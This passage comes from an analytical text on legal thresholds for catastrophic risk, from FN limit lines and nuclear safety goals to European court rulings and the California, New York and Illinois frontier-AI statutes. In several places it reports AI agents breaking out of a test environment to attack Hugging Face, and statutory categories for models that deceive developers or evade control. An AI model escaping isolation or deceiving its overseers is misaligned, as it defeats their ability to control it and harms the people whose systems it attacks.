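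A regulator can compare the plant's curve with a limit line of the form *F* = *C*/*N*^*a*. *C* is the frequency it tolerates for accidents with at least one death, and *a* determines how quickly its tolerance falls as the number of deaths, *N*, rises. Engineers draw both axes on logarithmic scales, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of minus *a*. With a slope of minus one, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of minus two, it must be a hundred times rarer.

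Under HSE's criterion, the risk from an industrial site is intolerable if accidents killing 50 or more people are likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on an inquiry into the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a football ground.

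HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised inspectors of major-hazard sites, drew a line with a slope of minus one through that point. Multiplying 1/5,000 by 50 gives the constant, 0.01, so the line is *F* = 0.01/*N*. This is the sliding scale *p* = *k*/*L* with *k* set at one-hundredth of a death a year. Each of the two tanks in the earlier example, with an expected loss of two deaths a year, would be 200 times over the limit.

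The former Dutch guideline was *F* = 0.001/*N*², with a slope of minus two. It started from a lower frequency and fell much faster.

| Deaths in one accident (at least) | British line: tolerated yearly frequency | Former Dutch guideline: tolerated yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion (10⁻¹⁵) |

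The last row extrapolates both rules far beyond the range they were made for, and neither regulator decided how often society should tolerate a million deaths. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) plots the British line only from one death to 1,000. The Dutch guideline was for individual industrial installations, such as chemical plants and filling stations for liquefied gas.

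The extrapolation shows how demanding these rules would be if a government applied them to AI. A sceptic might put the chance of an AI accident killing a million people at only one in a million over the next century. That is 1 in 100 million a year, which equals the British limit and is ten million times the Dutch one. Critics of this kind of rule object that it makes decisions depend entirely on tiny probabilities of vast harm.

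Neither rule had the full force of law, even for chemical plants. According to its guidance, HSE's policy was not to force owners to reduce a purely "societal" risk, meaning one that came from the size of the possible accident rather than from the danger to any individual. Stanley and colleagues note that no legislation contains the British criteria and that companies set their own targets, which can differ by orders of magnitude between similar plants. The Dutch guideline was a reference point, and municipalities had some freedom to depart from it if they gave reasons.

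The Netherlands has since dropped the guideline. Under its Environment Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024 (Provincie Drenthe, 2024), planners instead look at areas around a site where fire, explosion or toxic gas could kill people indoors. An evaluation had found that FN curves didn't match how officials and citizens thought about danger. The new approach focuses on an accident's effects, but it still needs a probability cutoff. In the 2020 plans, the edge of each area depended on the farthest-reaching accident with a yearly chance above 1 in 1 billion, and officials were still discussing whether to use 1 in 100 million instead.

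Limit lines also have a technical problem, discussed in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023). The British line can fail one plant and pass another that kills more people on average. Suppose one plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people about once in 9,000 years. It fails because the limit for 100 deaths is once in 10,000 years, though it kills only 0.011 people a year on average. A second plant has a risk curve that follows the line exactly from one death to 1,000. It passes, although its accidents kill about 0.075 people a year on average, nearly seven times as many. A regulator that cares about total deaths would need to look at the whole curve, as well as whether it crosses the line.

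### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for power reactors in a 1986 policy statement. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal for prompt death was a risk of no more than about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core.

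The two limits apply to an average person nearby, so unlike the British line, they don't tighten in proportion to the number of people an accident could kill.

Engineers can't wait thousands of years to see whether a reactor meets such a goal, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a possible disaster into steps whose frequencies they can estimate. Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000, and the reactor will lose all power about once in 200,000 years. The engineers repeat this for every other sequence that could damage the core and add up the results. They then estimate how often radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would kill.

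The answer depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If a flood or a shared design fault disables both generators 1 time in 1,000, the reactor will lose all power about once in 18,000 years, more than ten times as often as in the first calculation, which assumed independence.

People have long doubted such figures. In its document on the risks of nuclear power stations, HSE acknowledged that many experts thought the numbers too uncertain and too hard for the public to grasp. It published them because it believed that people should have an accurate account of the risks and how industry controls them. The world's reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, which is enough for a rough test of a claim of one accident in 10,000 years, but not of one accident in 100 million years.

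### Risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have tried to transfer the method to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors start with the features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and the tools it can use. They trace how each could lead to harm in society, record their evidence and assumptions, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. A workbook combines these estimates into a report card. Because historical data is scarce, assessors estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

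Broad probability ranges reflect uncertainty more honestly than precise guesses, but they are hard to compare with a legal limit. Suppose an attack requires three steps. Assessors estimate a 1% to 10% yearly chance of the first step, and the same range for each later step if the one before it succeeds. Multiplying the low ends gives one in a million a year, and multiplying the high ends gives one in a thousand. That range runs from HSE's "broadly acceptable" level to the most it tolerates for workers. A regulator could use it to decide which AI risks to investigate first, but not to prove that a model's risk was above or below a limit within that range.

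Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why this method is hard to apply to AI. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, cables and transformers, measure how often each fails, and combine the results, but they can't divide a modern AI model into parts in that way. The model's behaviour may also change with further training, and it can fail in ways that nobody designed or predicted.

For example, before the attack on Hugging Face, an assessor who trusted OpenAI to keep its agents apart would have treated the agents' failures as independent, like those of the two generators, and overlooked the possibility that hundreds of them would join the same attack.

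Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make this objection more generally in *Dark Speculation*. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to count it. By contrast, analysts can't list all the harms advanced AI might cause, because people have not yet imagined some of them. Probability theory ordinarily starts from a list of possible outcomes. If important ones are missing, better data about the others won't correct the estimate of total risk. Analysts also tend to expect disasters like those they have already seen.

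Carpenter and colleagues still see a use for estimates. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating the exercise would gradually identify events that nobody had imagined before. It could also reduce exaggerated fears, since a vague disaster may look less likely once somebody has to explain every step.

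They take their model from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. This shows that companies can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. But the quoted request covers only losses, whereas an FN curve also requires the frequency of such disasters, which is usually harder to defend for AI.

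Even with an incomplete list of pathways, a regulator has a case if the known ones add up to more than the limit and its estimates are sound, because finding others can only raise the total. If they add up to less, the developer still hasn't shown that its model is safe, because a missing pathway could be the largest. The result may then depend on who has the burden of proof. The Benzene opinion placed it on the agency, but noted that Congress has sometimes required the opponents of a rule to prove that a substance is safe. Under a statute like that, a developer would lose if it could not rule out harms missing from the list.

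## Danger, precaution and the right to life outside the United States

In the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court made the regulator prove that a risk was significant. Courts elsewhere have sometimes moved that burden to the company, and some have told governments to act on harm that is decades away. Germany, the European Union and Australia have tests for when officials may restrict a dangerous activity. The European Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice have considered when a government must act. The tests differ in how likely and how near the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and who must produce it.

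### Danger, risk and residual risk in Germany

German police may act against a *Gefahr* (danger), a situation likely enough to cause harm in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. Marburger (1981) explains that how likely the harm must be depends on its possible extent, so in exceptional cases even a remote possibility is enough. For example, police can clear a street because of a suspected bomb, even if it is probably a forgotten suitcase.

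German lawyers recognise two categories below danger. A risk is a possibility of harm too slight or too poorly understood to be a danger, though some statutes still require precautions against it. A residual risk is what remains after those precautions, and the law tolerates it. At a chemical store, a cracked tank would be a danger. A sound tank made of a new alloy, whose corrosion over thirty years nobody has studied, would be a risk. The chance that a meteorite hits the tank would be a residual risk. The boundaries are less clear in practice, and Marburger complained that writers on nuclear law had produced a deplorable variety of terms.

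The leading decision concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in western Germany. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only by taking every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the constitutional court.

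In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the act. It accepted that officials could license a reactor even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it had to be. The D.C. Circuit had used a similar sliding scale for lead two years earlier.

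The judges also reasoned that a demand for absolute safety would rule out almost all technology, because human knowledge has limits. They decided that once the best available science practically excludes an accident, all citizens must bear any remaining uncertainty. In 2010 the same court refused to hear a complaint that a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

This reasoning adds a minimum probability to the sliding scale. In the simple version, the required probability is *k*/*L*, the expected loss that justifies action divided by the possible loss. Under the Kalkar decision, the probability must also be at least *f*, the level below which science practically excludes the accident. The judges gave *f* no number. If *k* were one-hundredth of a death a year, as in the British limit line, and *L* were all eight billion people alive, *k*/*L* would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No engineer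 could show that a risk was that small, so only *f* would matter. An opponent of advanced AI would then have to argue that science has not practically excluded the catastrophe, which is not hard while experts' estimates of its probability range from negligible to 60% or more.

It would not necessarily win the case, though, because the judges left most of the decision to politicians. Nobody could yet know whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, and the court refused to replace parliament's judgement with its own. But it did require all branches of the state to try to recognise dangers in time, and parliament to act again if a danger later became somewhat probable. The judges were somewhat reassured that Kalkar was only a prototype and that a decision on industrial use would not come before the 1990s. AI developers test models before release for a similar reason, but OpenAI's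 agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

The Kalkar court preferred a flexible standard to a fixed one because it thought rigid safety rules would make people less safe. It reasoned that a law that refers to generally recognised technical rules lags behind new technology, because officials have to wait until most practitioners agree. The phrase "existing scientific knowledge" requires an operator to keep up with research. This is a reasonable objection to writing a numerical limit for AI into a statute, since the limit might be out of date within a year. The drawback of a flexible standard is that developers have less warning of what the law will require.

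German courts still use the category of residual risk. In its *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021), Germany's highest administrative court (BVerwG) held that a deliberate air crash into the buffer storage areas of a nuclear plant that its operator wanted to dismantle may count as a residual risk. An AI developer might rely on that decision if an attacker misused its model. The obvious reply is that the developer's own product would have helped the attacker, unlike a nuclear operator, which does not supply the aircraft.

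### The European Union's floor against conjecture

The German idea of precaution later spread to international environmental law. Estcourt (2014), in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, traces it from West German legislation to the Rio Declaration of 1992. A typical version, in the UN climate convention and quoted in *The Precautionary Principle*, provides that "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This leaves open how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

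An EU court addressed that question in a case about animal feed. Farmers used virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to make animals grow faster. The EU's Council of ministers withdrew its authorisation in 1998 because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. Pfizer sued, and the Court of First Instance ruled against it in September 2002 (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). According to a summary from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including that the Council had misapplied the precautionary principle.

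According to the passages quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, EU institutions can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious the harm would be, but they cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". Before acting, they must have a scientific assessment of how likely the harm is and how serious it could be.

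The Pfizer decision therefore requires a minimum level of evidence but no minimum probability. In principle, a ban could rest on a well-documented one-in-a-million chance of harm, but not on an unsupported claim that the chance is 50%. The evidence requirement deals with the main weakness of the simple sliding scale, its openness to poorly supported claims of total ruin.

In the earlier example of a released model that helped with making a dangerous virus, the developer's own tests would probably be enough to meet the Pfizer floor, even before any attack. The risk of human extinction through loss of control would be harder to establish. Surveys of AI researchers collect opinions, which a court could call conjecture unless experiments supported them. The Hugging Face breach is verified, but it is weak evidence of this larger risk. A risk assessment like the one Wisakanto and colleagues propose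 might help. Its estimates are too broad to compare with a numerical limit, but EU law does not set one for this purpose.

In the Pfizer case, the regulators had to produce the risk assessment, and the company then had to show that they had made an obvious mistake. The burden is different for products that need approval before sale. *Fact or Fiction* analyses a later case about whether the EU's pesticide rules respect the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice held that the rules must give authorities enough information to assess the risk, and a company that wants approval has to supply it. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get this kind of approval first.

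The Pfizer ruling also leaves officials a good deal of choice, because it established only that the Council could ban the antibiotic, not that it had to. Someone who wants to force an unwilling government to restrict AI would need a different legal basis.

### Two conditions in Australia

Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile coverage. Residents feared the radiation, and Hornsby council refused permission against the advice of its own officers. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which could decide the application afresh.

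*Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) describes how Justice Preston turned the principle into a test that requires both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. To judge how serious a threat is, officials can consider how widespread and lasting the damage would be, whether it could be managed, and how much time and money it would take to reverse. They can also consider public concern, but they must ask whether it is rational and supported by evidence.

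If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the project's developer. Officials must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. A developer who cannot show this can still get permission, because environmental damage is only one of the matters that officials weigh, and any precaution must be proportionate. They might approve the project in stages and tighten the conditions if monitoring reveals a problem.

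The burden never shifted in Telstra's own case because expert witnesses said the antennas would not conceivably harm anyone's health, and the residents had no scientific evidence to the contrary. The court allowed the antennas. Opponents must already have scientific evidence of a serious threat before the burden shifts, which limits how much the shift helps them.

For the model that helped with a virus, the developer's own tests could supply that evidence. There would be scientific uncertainty too, because nobody knows how much the model raises the chance of an attack. The developer would then have to show that its filters made the threat negligible, which would be difficult if outside testers kept getting around them. Under the American waste statute, the plaintiffs would have to prove the danger. But Australian law attaches the principle to environmental damage, so a legislature would first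 have to extend it to AI.

Other Australian decisions show how the principle works for slow harms. In Victoria, according to Estcourt, planners must allow for a sea-level rise of at least 0.8 metres by 2100, so a flood at the end of the century can affect a building permit today. But in a 2011 case, the developer already had a permit that predated the policy and only wanted to change the design, so the tribunal accepted that something would be built and considered which version was acceptable. A regulator would be in a similar position with an AI model that anyone can already download. It could impose conditions on the next model but would have little control over the existing one.

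### The right to life in Strasbourg

People can sue a government under the European Convention on Human Rights for doing too little to protect their rights. Article 2 protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life. The usual test for a state's duty to protect life comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father. The court held that a state violates Article 2 if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The family lost that part of the case because the police never had clear enough warning.

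The court applied the duty more broadly in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), finding that Turkey had violated Article 2 after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned of the danger about two years earlier. The authorities knew that an explosion could happen and who lived nearby, although nobody could have predicted the date or which residents would die.

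In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the harm was slower and its cause less clear. For decades, criminal groups, companies and residents had dumped, buried and burned waste in an area near Naples where about 2.9 million people live. A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. It also cited a health report that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities. In 1997 an informer told parliament how hazardous waste was being buried on a large scale, but the state kept his statements secret until 2013.

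Italy argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the pollution and particular illnesses. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, notes that earlier right-to-life claims about the environment had repeatedly failed for lack of such proof. This time the court did not require individuals to prove that the waste had caused their own cancers, only that they faced a serious, genuine and ascertainable risk. Scientific uncertainty about the effect on a particular person did not remove the state's duty to protect them, because otherwise the state could avoid the duty by denying the problem.

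The court also found that the risk was imminent because the pollution was continuing. American courts take a similar view of carcinogens that a polluter has already released. The court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, with independent monitoring and a public information platform, within two years of the judgment becoming final.

Plaintiffs in AI cases could cite the ruling on causation, but the evidence in Italy was much stronger than any they have for a future catastrophe. Tons of hazardous waste were already in the soil, and cancer rates had been rising for years. Heri points out that the court was addressing the problem after decades of inaction.

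### Climate harm that is decades away

The climate cases are a better guide to harm mostly in the future. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on the Convention's rights to life and to private and family life. The government objected that the danger was not specific enough. The court answered that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm may not appear for decades.

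A Swiss association of older women and four individual women brought a climate case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2020. The court found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and unanimously that it had violated the right of access to a court (*Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024). It based the Article 8 finding on a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on life, health and quality of life.

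The four women still lost their individual claims for lack of standing, the stake that a person must show before a court will hear the case. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* explains that an individual must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change, face a significant risk from them, and have a pressing need for individual protection. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the judges called this an "especially high threshold". They set it high because the court does not hear complaints brought merely on behalf of the public, and under a looser test almost everyone could claim to be a victim of climate change.

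The association could sue because the court made a special rule for climate cases. In the Italian case, the court refused to extend that rule to pollution and turned away the local associations, as well as individuals who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in the polluted area. Heri doubts the distinction because both carbon dioxide and toxic waste come from many sources and harm people over a wide area.

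An AI case would have the same problem. Unless the judges made another exception, nonprofit groups like those suing AI companies in the United States would probably lack standing in Strasbourg. An individual who feared human extinction would be no more exposed to the risk than anyone else. Someone with a narrower complaint, such as a patient at a hospital whose systems AI agents keep attacking, might have a better chance of standing.

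Climate plaintiffs also have evidence that AI plaintiffs lack. Scientists have measured the warming and can estimate how much more a given quantity of emissions will cause. The Dutch court could order a percentage cut in emissions because emissions can be measured. Slow loss of control to AI has no comparable measure, so a judge who accepted that the danger was real would still struggle to say how far the government must reduce it.

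### Harm across borders

An AI-assisted epidemic would spread beyond the country where the developer trained the model. Under customary international law, a state must take reasonable care, known as due diligence, to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states.

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out this duty in draft articles in 2001. The articles cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so a lower probability is enough when the potential harm is greater. They apply only to activities that may do harm through their physical consequences. An epidemic would qualify, but it is less clear that stolen data or the gradual transfer of decisions to AI would.

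In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to climate change. It held that states must meet a demanding standard of care and cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and it can be responsible for its own contribution even though many other states also emit. A government that hosts frontier developers could face a similar argument if it left them unregulated. But the opinion is not binding, and no court has decided how much care a state must take over AI.

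### What governments owe and what developers owe

Human rights law and the duty to prevent harm across borders bind governments, not companies. Private individuals and businesses did the dumping near Naples, but Italy was the defendant. According to Heri, the court required Italy to find out where the contamination was, manage the risk, investigate the effects on health, combat illegal dumping and tell people what it knew. For AI, a similar judgment might require a government to test models, follow up serious incidents and publish the results. It would affect developers only when the government passed or enforced a law. The United States, where several of the leading developers are based, is not a party to the Convention.

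The German, EU and Australian tests can affect a company more directly, because officials may refuse it a licence or take its product off the market, but only if a statute covers the activity. Some countries also have criminal endangerment offences that can apply to individuals.

None of these judgments concerned AI. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI to nuclear power, though they focus mainly on liability and safety documentation. They note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their models. That would impose a duty directly on the developer, which neither the Strasbourg court nor the International Court of Justice can do.

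The table compares the tests, including the points on which the courts have left room for argument.

| Test | How likely? | How near? | What evidence? | Who must prove it? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Kalkar | Less likely if the harm is graver, unless science practically excludes it | No fixed period for nuclear licences | Current science and technology | Mainly the operator seeking a licence | The operator, under official supervision |
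| EU: Pfizer | No fixed minimum | No fixed period | A scientific risk assessment, not conjecture | The regulator, or the company if it needs prior approval | Officials may act, and companies must then comply |
| Australia: Telstra | No fixed minimum | Can be decades away | Scientific evidence of a serious or irreversible threat | The developer, once there is evidence of a threat and uncertainty about it | Officials, by proportionate measures |
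| European right to life: Cannavacciuolo | A serious and genuine risk | Imminent, though illness may come later | Evidence of exposure and general health studies | The applicants, but not the cause of their own illness | The state |
| Climate rights: Urgenda and KlimaSeniorinnen | A serious risk | Can be decades away | Established climate science | The applicants, who must also have standing | The state |
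| International duty of prevention | High for significant harm, low for disastrous harm | No fixed period | Full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Usually the state that complains | The state where the activity takes place |

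## Catastrophic-risk thresholds in AI statutes

German, EU and Australian officials can restrict a dangerous technology only if a statute covers it. Several legislatures have now passed AI statutes. The California, New York and Illinois statutes define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, but none lets officials stop a model because it poses such a risk. The EU can take a model off the market, but its definition of the danger is much vaguer.

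### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

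The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

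- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and a fall in share prices does not count as property loss.

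The legislature set exact minimums for deaths and dollar losses but gave no figure for "foreseeable and material", so whoever applies the law must decide how probable the harm has to be. By contrast, the one-in-a-million limits that regulators use for individual risk specify the probability.

### Deadlines, fines and the developer's own thresholds

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could be catastrophic. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

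SB 53 sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk a model may pose. A company could honestly publish an alarming assessment and still release the model without breaking this law, as long as the company's own framework allowed it.

The word "imminent" affects only how quickly a developer must report a critical safety incident. The developer normally has 15 days after discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

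Most incidents on the statute's list involve harm that has already happened. They include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

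The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which shows how narrow the list is. The deception category probably fits best. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not to deceive. But a lawyer could argue that escaping from a badly isolated environment isn't deception.

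Only the state attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, for up to $1 million per violation. The clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but faces no fine under this clause for failing to do so.

The statute also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Employees can therefore report a danger on weaker evidence than a court would usually need to act on it.

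### What California gave up

The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before training a covered model, the developer would also have needed the ability to shut it down promptly.

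The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties" and did not require them to result from a single incident. It also covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 appears to exclude that case, because a hacker who directs the model is supervising it.

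An "unreasonable risk" standard would have let a judge use something like the sliding scale that the D.C. Circuit applied to lead. Courts usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing its probability and severity against the burden of avoiding it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic might therefore have been unreasonable even if the same chance of a power cut was not.

The main dispute over California's SB 1047 was whether the state could sue before a disaster. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had objected to an earlier version because the attorney general could sue for negligence even if nothing had gone wrong. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators amended it in August, and according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, the attorney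 general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* argued that this and other concessions had effectively erased the bill's enforcement mechanisms.

The amended text doesn't support so strong a reading. The attorney general could still seek a fine if a violation caused harm or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". He could also seek an injunction, for which the bill did not require harm or imminence. Existing California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. Calvin considered that standard "high but reachable when truly necessary". The amendments also removed explicit references to shutdown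 and deletion as remedies.

The fine was less useful against slow harms. The bill did not make clear whether "imminent" described only "risk" or also "threat to public safety". If it described both, a developer whose models were gradually reducing people's ability to correct them might have avoided a fine until the danger was close.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. SB 53 only partly addresses these objections. It imposes much lighter duties but uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a small model that was very good at designing viruses would still fall outside it.

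After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, and SB 53 follows its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to another Assembly analysis, but the enacted text does not.

SB 53 allows fines before anyone is hurt, which the amended SB 1047 allowed only for an imminent risk or threat. But SB 53's fines are for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises. They are also much smaller than SB 1047's, which were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million.

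The attorney general cannot use SB 53 to ask a judge whether a release is too dangerous. Anyone who wants a court to decide that has to use older laws, such as public nuisance, which SB 53 leaves in force.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Developers would have had to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The National Law Review's list of these incidents includes the theft or escape of model weights and the critical failure of controls, and it doesn't mention any requirement that someone be hurt.

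Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only a revised RAISE Act, which Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes as "narrower and less punitive". She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

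New York's amended bill (New York State Senate, 2026) defines catastrophic risk the same way California does. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company could gain time by investigating slowly. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

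The act also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) saw this as an attempt to soften the act's effect on liability. This defense could matter most in the biological case, where the developer would blame the attacker.

From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the regulator can add reporting requirements by rule. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives the regulator no power to refuse permission because a model is dangerous. A company that never filed could owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue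 that makes a developer "large".

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt this template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, and its reporting deadlines, fines and disclosure statement are close to New York's. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit begin a year later.

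Under the Illinois statute, the auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to these as safety audits of frontier models. The law firm Akerman called the bill "intentionally modest" shortly before it became law.

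An audit could still improve the evidence. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. If a company had ignored warnings from its own staff, an auditor might find out before an accident happened.

### Federal efforts to displace state law

Congress can override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of their own, although Illinois would require the federal standard to include independent audits.

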